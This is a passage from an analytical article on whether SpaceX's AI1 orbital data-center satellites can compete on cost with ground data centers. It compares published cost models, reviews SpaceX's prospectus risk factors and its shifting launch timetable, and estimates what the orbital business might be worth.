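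But expensive chips also make every lost hour of computing expensive. If dead processors and limited power make AI1 do a fifth less work than the same rack on the ground, each unit of work costs about 45% more than on the ground. The lost work costs SpaceX about four times as much as launching the satellite at $200 per kilogram. Chip reliability and solar array size therefore matter more to AI1's economics than the difference between launch prices of $200 and $100 per kilogram, which gets much more attention.

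The same logic applies to the orbits tilted about 30 degrees, where satellites spend a third of their time in shadow. An AI1 that paused computing in shadow would cost around three-quarters more per unit of work than a ground rack, even if no chips failed. This gives SpaceX a strong economic reason to fill the sun-synchronous orbits first.

### Turyshev's break-even condition

Turyshev turns the comparison into an inequality. To compete for ordinary computing work, an orbital data center has to satisfy

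(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_terr

L is the cost of launching a kilogram, and B is the cost of building, assembling and testing a kilogram of spacecraft. The sum of L and B is multiplied by m, the spacecraft's mass in kilograms per kilowatt of computing. C_link is the cost per kilowatt of the connection to the ground, and C_ops covers operations, insurance and disposal. On the other side, C_terr is the cost per kilowatt of power supply, cooling and buildings on the ground. Neither side includes the cost of processors. The work also has to stay below the limit on data per kilowatt-hour, which chatbots easily do.

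In Turyshev's example, m is 40 kg per kilowatt and C_terr is $10,000 to $40,000. Launch and construction together can then cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, even if links and operations are free. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit.

AI1 does much better if it reaches its target weight. At 17.9 kg per kilowatt of average power, the allowance rises to between $560 and $2,240 per kilogram. With launch at $200 per kilogram and the spacecraft at Starlink's price, AI1 needs an allowance of about $880 per kilogram, averaged over its whole mass. It would satisfy the inequality against any ground site that costs more than about $15,800 per kilowatt, which includes most of Turyshev's range. A satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt, at the same cost per kilogram, would satisfy it only against sites that cost more than about $35,000 per kilowatt. At SpaceX's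 own reported ground cost of $2,700 per kilowatt, the allowance is $150 per kilogram, so AI1 would not satisfy the inequality.

Passing this test isn't enough, because the inequality compares purchase prices without considering how long the purchases last. It also leaves out the electricity that orbit saves, about $2,600 per kilowatt over five years at 6 cents, but that is a smaller omission. Turyshev adds both in a separate calculation of cost per kilowatt-hour and includes a penalty for satellites that die early:

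penalty = λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

λ is the share of satellites lost per year, and T is the planned life in years. If 10% are lost each year and the plan is for five years, computing costs 27% more. At the loss rate of 1 to 3% that Turyshev's later study sets as a target, the penalty is only 3 to 8%.

Turyshev also calculates that the penalty rises from 27% to 93% if obsolescence is included and chips on the ground improve by 20% a year. The higher figure can mislead, because racks on the ground age just as fast. A fair comparison would charge orbit only for the months its chips spend in testing, on the rocket and climbing to their orbit before they earn revenue, and for the loss of the option to upgrade early.

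The cost of the data link depends heavily on the type of work. Turyshev calculates the cost of buying capacity from a relay network such as Starlink by multiplying the energy used, the data transferred per kilowatt-hour, and the price per gigabyte. At one cent per gigabyte, compact text from a chatbot would cost about $8 per kilowatt a year. Analyzing uploaded HD video would cost about $7,000, more than AI1's spacecraft and launch combined. SpaceX owns Starlink and could charge itself less, but it would lose sales to other customers whenever the network was busy.

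### Why the published models disagree

Several other groups have published cost models, whose results range from near parity to three times the ground cost. *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times for four independent models. Canales, a former Viasat employee, doesn't name the models in the public summary of the briefing, but three well-known models give figures within that range or close to it.

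Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* gives the smallest premium, estimating that a 100 MW constellation costs about 50% more per kilowatt than a comparable ground facility today. The consulting firm assumes equal chip prices, a five-year chip life and a Falcon 9 launch cost of $600 per kilogram, less than a fifth of the list price. It says a gigawatt would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights, which implies a mass of 23 kg per kilowatt. At $600 per kilogram, launch would then cost $14 million per megawatt. Bain says this is more than the cost of the computing hardware, so the chips it assumes must be far cheaper than SpaceX's spending suggests. At Falcon 9's list price, launch would cost $75 million per megawatt. Bain expects orbital data centers to start becoming cheaper than ground facilities by the mid-2030s if launch falls to $50–100 per kilogram.

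*Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report by Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026), gives a higher estimate of $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit over 20 years, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. They assume that launch costs $1,500 per kilogram today. Judging by their total for a gigawatt, they also assume 20 kg per kilowatt, which is close to AI1's target.

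Processors make up half of BCG's orbital cost, and launch only about a fifth. The processors come to at least $330 million per megawatt, more than the entire ground data center costs with its chips. BCG's model must therefore assume that data centers use up far more processors in orbit than on the ground. BCG writes that unprotected electronics in low orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Google's beam test. If BCG has overestimated how fast chips fail, its premium of 2.5 to 3 times is too high.

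In BCG's forecasts, lower failure rates narrow the cost gap between data centers in orbit and on the ground. If launch costs fall by two-thirds and satellites weigh half as much, an orbital data center would cost 1.8 times as much as one on the ground at a 30% failure rate and 1.5 times as much at 10%. In the most favorable case, with large satellites and Starship's full savings, it would cost 1.2 times as much at a 10% failure rate and 1.1 times as much at 5%.

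A calculator by the space engineer Andrew McCalip puts the cost of a gigawatt in orbit at $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground, according to the TechCrunch article *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. That implies a ground cost of around $15 billion, which is too little to include the latest chips at anything near SpaceX's rate of spending. Adding $30 billion of chips to each side would reduce the ratio from almost 3 to 1.6. Much of the apparent disagreement between cost models comes from whether they include chips.

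*Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) summarizes a later paper by Turyshev that is the closest match to AI1's worked example. In Turyshev's paper, with launch at $100 per kilogram, a data center in orbit costs 19 to 29% more than one on the ground and breaks even when ground electricity reaches about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same launch price, AI1's spacecraft and launch would match the cost of an ordinary site paying 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, if the chips worked equally well in orbit and on the ground. Data centers in Texas pay less than a third of that, and even California's industrial price is around 21 cents.

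Turyshev also tested whether it would help to replace only the computers and keep the solar panels in orbit. This cuts the launched mass by 43%, but the cost per calculation by only 10%, because new processors and memory are expensive. Replacing only the processors is worse, since the old memory and networking limit the new chips. These results support SpaceX's choice to discard whole satellites, at least while chips cost so much.

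| Model | Launch price per kg | Mass per kW | Orbital cost as a multiple of ground cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company, today | $600 | 23 kg | about 1.5 |
| Elbert and colleagues, today | $1,500 | 20 kg | 2.5–3 |
| Elbert and colleagues, in 5–10 years | about $500 | 10 kg | 1.5–1.8 |
| McCalip, apparently without chips | not given | not given | almost 3 |
| Turyshev's later paper | $100 | not given | 1.19–1.29 |
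| AI1 example, same output as on the ground | $200 | 17.9 kg | 1.17 |
| AI1 example, a fifth less output | $200 | 17.9 kg | 1.46 |

Google's often-cited threshold of $200 per kilogram compares the cost of launch with the cost of energy on the ground, leaving out the price of the spacecraft and the building. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, Google expects launch prices to fall below that threshold by the mid-2030s, making the two costs comparable. At $200 per kilogram, launching AI1 costs about $715 per kilowatt per year over its five-year life. That is similar to the cost of electricity on the ground, which is $526 per kilowatt per year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and $700 at 8 cents.

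van Berkel's result has the same gap. Launching a gigawatt at $200 per kilogram costs $2 billion, which is modest beside the $35 billion to $60 billion for building and equipping a ground data center of that size. This assumes 100 kW per ton, and at AI1's average power the launches would cost $3.6 billion. But manufacturing the satellites, apart from their computers, would add about $12 billion at Starlink's price per kilogram, and van Berkel doesn't include that.

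### Customers who might pay a premium

Some buyers may accept a higher price. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), published by the University of Virginia, considers cost parity unlikely in the near term but argues that the strategic value of orbital computing may outweigh the expense. A military might well pay 50% more for computers that a local power failure can't affect. Other possible buyers, according to Elbert and colleagues, are governments that want to keep sensitive data off foreign networks and owners of satellites that collect data in orbit.

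They estimate that orbit could win 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year. Most of that would have to come from customers who don't need immediate results, because the other uses are fairly specialized. This part of the forecast is weak. Customers who can wait could use orbit, but they could equally send their work to the cheapest data center on the ground, wherever it is, so they have no reason to pay more for orbit.

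### What earlier power is worth

Defenders have a much better reply: getting power sooner may be worth more than the money saved by building on the ground. Securing electricity for a new AI data center can take 5 to 15 years in parts of Britain and North America, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). Space Insider gives 5 to 8 years for large new sites in the United States and Europe. If a company's chips would otherwise sit unused for years, it could afford to pay a great deal to get power sooner.

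Johnsen told analysts in August that SpaceX's new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. Musk guessed that Rubin processors would bring in $30 to $50 per watt, presumably each year. His guess fits Space Insider's report that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors on the ground, or about $100,000 per processor a year. At Musk's rate, an AI1 averaging 120 kW would earn $3.6 million to $6 million in its first year.

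The spacecraft and launch cost about $1 million more than an ordinary ground site in the starting case, which is two to three months of that revenue. A fifth less output over five years adds about six months, if the price of computing halves every two years. An AI1 that began work about nine months before a ground rack would therefore make up the difference. Even at Falcon 9's list price, a head start of about two to two and a half years would be enough. Orbit looks like a good deal compared with a five-year wait for the grid, and critics who compare only the cost per kilowatt-hour leave out the value of starting earlier.

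The calculation exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because a company waiting for power can also wait to buy its chips, and will get better ones. It also assumes that computing stays as scarce as it was in 2026. Google and the AI company Anthropic, SpaceX's other large customer, have negotiated the right to end their contracts early, so SpaceX can't count on the prices they agreed to for an AI1 launched in 2028.

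The larger problem is that orbit has to compete with the fastest site on the ground, not the one with the slowest grid queue. A chatbot can run from a data center in London or Texas, as long as the law lets the data travel. A company can also install gas turbines or batteries instead of waiting for the grid. If this doubled its electricity price to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, one rack would cost an extra $63,000 a year, compared with an extra $246,000 for the spacecraft and launch. With launch at $200 per kilogram, the company could pay up to 29 cents per kilowatt-hour on the ground before AI1 became the cheaper way to avoid the wait. The case for orbit therefore depends on turbines, land or permits running short almost everywhere, which could happen if demand keeps growing at its current rate.

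SpaceX has not had chips sitting idle for lack of power, and it plans to have spare power on the ground, so launching a rack would save it no time. Musk told analysts that this surplus is logical "given the relative expense of GPUs versus balance of system", meaning that an idle building costs much less than an idle rack. The argument for launching racks to avoid a wait for power is stronger for a competitor that has chips but no power, although that company could also rent space from SpaceX on the ground.

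SpaceX also adds capacity faster on the ground than it could in orbit. The 0.4 GW it added on the ground in the second quarter equals the average power of about 3,300 AI1s. Launching that many in three months would take at least 72 full Starships. If Musk's forecast for 2027 is right, SpaceX will add at least 5.5 GW on the ground that year, more than twice what it could add by launching a Starship full of AI1s every day.

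## What SpaceX told investors about the risks and the timetable

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Four months later, SpaceX warned in its prospectus that its orbital plans rely on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". In the same document, it called itself the only company with a commercially viable path to orbital computing at scale.

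The two statements in the prospectus are compatible, because SpaceX could be the only company with a path to profit and still not make one. Its claim to be the only one is debatable, since Blue Origin also builds its own rockets and has applied to launch data center satellites. The Davos forecast is much harder to reconcile with the warning. The different legal rules for a prospectus and a conference remark partly explain the discrepancy.

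### What risk factors are for

The US securities regulator requires a company that sells shares to the public to discuss the main factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". Its rules discourage warnings that could apply to any business, and a company that includes them has to put them under a separate heading at the end. The company doesn't have to say how likely each risk is.

These warnings also protect SpaceX if Starmind fails and investors sue. Investors who sue over a misleading registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but SpaceX can answer that it warned them. Lawyers tend to include any serious risk they can think of, because naming it does little harm and leaving it out could be expensive. The warning about commercial viability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that SpaceX's engineers expect AI1 to fail.

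The warning is more than boilerplate, though, because a vague or outdated warning gives a company little protection against lawsuits. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, which had told investors that its risks were unchanged even though its subsidiary Google had already found a flaw that exposed users' data. SpaceX would likewise have taken a legal risk if it had called the technology merely unproven when it knew that a crucial test had failed. The wording is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX knew of no such failure in May, but it would fit equally well if SpaceX had not yet run the crucial tests.

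The risk factors also affect how much weight to give Musk's later forecasts. A 1995 law protects companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering. SpaceX therefore had good reason to be careful when it wrote "as early as 2028" in the prospectus. Once its shares were trading, the law could protect its forecasts too. SpaceX opened its August earnings call by announcing "forward-looking statements" and referring listeners to the risks in its filings. Musk could then give an optimistic launch date with little legal risk, as long as he didn't know it was false.

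### Which objections SpaceX accepts as risks

SpaceX names six of the critics' objections in its own prospectus: radiation, repeated heating and cooling, debris, dependence on its own launches, the limited life of satellites, and the lack of precedent for orbital data centers at this scale.

The list doesn't show which risks matter most. For AI1, the satellite's lifespan is among the most important. In the worked cost example, retiring a satellite after three years instead of five would raise the annual cost of the spacecraft and launch by 55%. The total radiation dose at 600 km looks much less worrying. Reliance on Starship has become a smaller risk since May, because the rocket has reached orbit and returned. The risks from temperature cycles and debris depend heavily on which orbits SpaceX uses.

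Investors also have little power to stop the project if they come to doubt it. In the confidential 30 March draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX warned that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. It also cautioned that its market size estimates "may prove to be inaccurate". Its sources for market data included JLL and BCG, whose own reports were more cautious about orbital computing than SpaceX was.

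### How the dates have moved

SpaceX has given separate dates for a first test in orbit and for large-scale deployment. Two people who attended investor presentations said that executives had promised a preliminary demonstration by the end of 2027, according to gmt8press' *SpaceX plans to launch a demonstration of space AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026). InternetUA's *Мільйон супутників для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report from late June, gave early 2027 for the first two AI1 prototypes. The timetable last changed on 7 November, when Musk spoke by video link to a Baron Capital investment conference. *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported a target of the third quarter of 2027, with "massive scale" by 2029.

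| Date in 2026 | Occasion | First satellites | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Prospectus | not given | deployment begins "as early as 2028" |
| June | AI1's unveiling | two prototypes in early 2027 | not given |
| Reported 10 June | Investor presentations | demonstration by the end of 2027 | not given |
| No date | Starmind website | not given | thousands, beginning "as soon as late 2027" |
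| 4 August | Second-quarter earnings call | 2027 | not given |
| 24 August | Musk's post on X | fourth quarter of 2027 | "significant scale in 2028" |
| 7 November | Baron conference | third quarter of 2027 | "massive scale" by 2029 |

Musk's 2027 date is compatible with the prospectus, because SpaceX could fly a few test satellites in 2027 and begin deployment in 2028. *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (Ehsan, 2026) goes too far in treating the two as contradictory. The prospectus does conflict with the website, where SpaceX promises to start deploying thousands of satellites in late 2027.

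The first launch has slipped by at least several months since June if the early prototypes were supposed to carry the same Nvidia computer. Prototypes with simpler hardware could still fly first. The dates for larger numbers have probably slipped too, from 2028 to 2029, but Musk has never defined "significant" or "massive" scale. SpaceX used a similar phrase, "space-based compute at massive scale", when Nvidia announced the Kyber Galaxy computer on 1 December (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). A hundred AI1s would provide 12 MW, and ten thousand would provide 1.2 GW. The license doesn't clarify the intended scale either, since its first deadline requires just one satellite by November 2033.

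Musk's short-term forecasts have also slipped. On 4 August he said the next Starship flight was tentatively due at the end of that month and might include catching the upper stage. Starship flew on 28 September, and SpaceX caught the upper stage on the following flight, in November. A few weeks' delay is normal for a new rocket, but the first AI1 launch also depends on a new computer, solar array and radiator, so a 2028 launch would not be surprising.

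Early satellites would also need time to produce useful data. Two prototypes with 72 processors each would have about 13 processor failures in a year at a 9% failure rate and about 7 at a 5% rate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If SpaceX launches in September 2027 and starts building in quantity in early 2028, it will have to choose its spare parts and satellite lifetime with little evidence from orbit.

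### The forecast from Davos

Musk predicted that space would be cheapest within two to three years, which means by January 2029 at the latest. He gave the same range again in March, and InternetUA was still reporting it in June. If each repetition counts as a new forecast, the deadline is later.

Even on Musk's November schedule, the first Nvidia-equipped satellites will have spent at most about 18 months in orbit by January 2029, so nobody will know by then whether an AI1 lasts the five years that the cost comparison assumes. SpaceX would also have to cut its costs very quickly, because in the worked example orbit costs 17% more than an ordinary ground site even with launch at $200 per kilogram.

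The forecast therefore looks very unlikely to come true on time unless electricity or permits become so scarce that companies can't get ground sites at any reasonable price.

### What the third-quarter results changed

SpaceX reported its third-quarter results on 20 October. Revenue rose 161% from a year earlier to $14.6 billion, and net income was $4.4 billion (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). AI revenue, none of which came from orbital data centers, reached $7.6 billion and overtook Starlink's. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to leases of computing power, the acquisition of the coding company Cursor, and SpaceX's own Grok models.

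The results show that SpaceX can easily afford to test AI1. At the prices in the worked example, ten satellites would cost about $70 million, including $5 million per satellite for computers. Prototypes cost more than production models, but even at ten times that price, the batch would cost less than 4% of the $19.6 billion SpaceX spent on capital equipment in the third quarter.

SpaceX's spending plans can also change quickly. In August, finance chief Bret Johnsen told analysts to expect capital spending in each of the next two quarters of about the same amount as the second quarter's $18.4 billion. In October he roughly doubled the fourth-quarter forecast, to between $35 billion and $40 billion. The company could therefore quickly put money into building AI1s if the tests went well, or move it to ground data centers, which Johnsen said were paying for themselves in less than a year.

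Investors can't easily see how much SpaceX is spending on Starmind. The company divides its results into rockets, Starlink and AI, with no separate line for orbital computing. Of the $18.4 billion in capital spending in the second quarter, $15.8 billion supported AI computing. The remaining $2.6 billion had to cover Starship, launch sites, satellite production and ground stations. Unless SpaceX counts some of Starmind's costs as AI computing, the project accounted for at most a small part of the total.

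### Figures SpaceX has not disclosed

SpaceX has not published AI1's mass breakdown, radiator temperature, expected failure rate, cost or test results, and it gave none of them on the August call. Outsiders can estimate some of these from other figures. For example, *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) puts the weight of Kyber Galaxy at roughly half a metric ton.

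| Undisclosed figure | What is public | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each part | 70 kW per ton for the satellite; about 0.5 tons for the computer | whether the solar array and radiator can be light enough |
| Radiator temperature | 110 m² of panel and 120 kW of average computing power | whether the chips can run at full speed |
| Expected failure rate | redundant pumps and thrusters | how much computing a satellite delivers over its life |
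| Cost per satellite | nothing from SpaceX | whether orbit can compete with the ground |
| Test results | an image of the deployable radiator | how far the design figures can be trusted |

SpaceX's figures for AI1's total mass differ. Its advertised power per ton implies 2.14 tons, while its debris calculations for the FCC use 3 tons. InternetUA reports a SpaceX estimate that one Starship could carry 30 to 50 AI1s, which implies 2 to 3.3 tons each for a 100-ton payload. If the computer weighs half a ton, everything else could weigh about 1.6 tons in a 2.14-ton satellite and 2.5 tons in a 3-ton one. The higher total would make the solar array much easier to build, but fewer satellites would fit on each launch.

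SpaceX has ordinary reasons to keep some of this private. The design may still be changing, and Blue Origin would want to know its costs. US law also lets a company withhold important facts about a product unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the omission would make its other statements misleading to investors. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the radiator temperature, because competitors can already estimate it from the power and area.

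Analysts have not pressed for these figures either. On the August call, they asked about Starlink, ground data centers, capital spending and Starship, but not about Starmind. The shareholder questions SpaceX chose to read out didn't mention it. When an analyst asked about robots, Musk said that satellites are autonomous and "do not need servicing", but didn't say how often he expects AI1's parts to fail.

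### What the orbital business might be worth

Forecasts for SpaceX differ so much that orbital computing could be either its largest business or a minor one. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026), written before the company published its accounts, forecasts total revenue of $150 billion for SpaceX in 2040, with $95 billion in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. BCG expects the market for orbital AI computing alone to reach $240 billion to $320 billion a year by then.

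PitchBook's forecast already looks too low. SpaceX's annualized third-quarter revenue is $58 billion, almost two-fifths of the forecast for 2040. But the recent growth came from ground-based AI and Starlink, so it does little to support BCG's forecast for orbit.

Neither forecast includes a value for Starmind, so the table gives a rough estimate based on BCG's market figures. It assumes SpaceX wins half of the market, investors in 2040 pay 20 times annual profit, and investors today want a return of 10% a year, which makes a dollar in 2040 worth about 26 cents at the end of 2026. The sceptical case assumes the market reaches only a quarter of BCG's lower figure, because customers who can wait for results have little reason to pay extra for orbit.

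| | Sceptical case | Favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital market in 2040 | $60 billion | $320 billion |
| SpaceX's share | $30 billion | $160 billion |
| Profit after tax | 15%, or $4.5 billion | 25%, or $40 billion |
| Value in 2040 | $90 billion | $800 billion |
| Value at the end of 2026 | $24 billion | $211 billion |
| Share of a $1.75 trillion company | 1.4% | 12% |

If Canales is right that SpaceX will build a pilot fleet at most, the orbital data center business is worth close to nothing. The more optimistic assumption that SpaceX wins the whole market would double the favorable estimate, to about a quarter of the valuation SpaceX sought in June. Under either assumption, most of that valuation has to come from its other businesses.

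Even these estimates may be too high, because they count all of Starmind's profit as new. If SpaceX puts a rack in orbit that it could have run on the ground, only the difference in profit adds to the company's value, and that difference is probably negative now. Starmind adds the most value if SpaceX runs out of places to build on the ground while customers still want more computing.

Musk's revenue forecast is far higher than PitchBook's. On the August call, he said SpaceX now projects internally that it will reach $1 trillion in revenue in 2030 instead of 2031. At his guess of $30 to $50 in revenue per watt, 20 to 33 GW of Rubin processors would bring in that much. SpaceX hopes to have close to 10 GW on the ground by the end of 2027, so it could in principle reach the target without Starmind if it kept building there and prices held.
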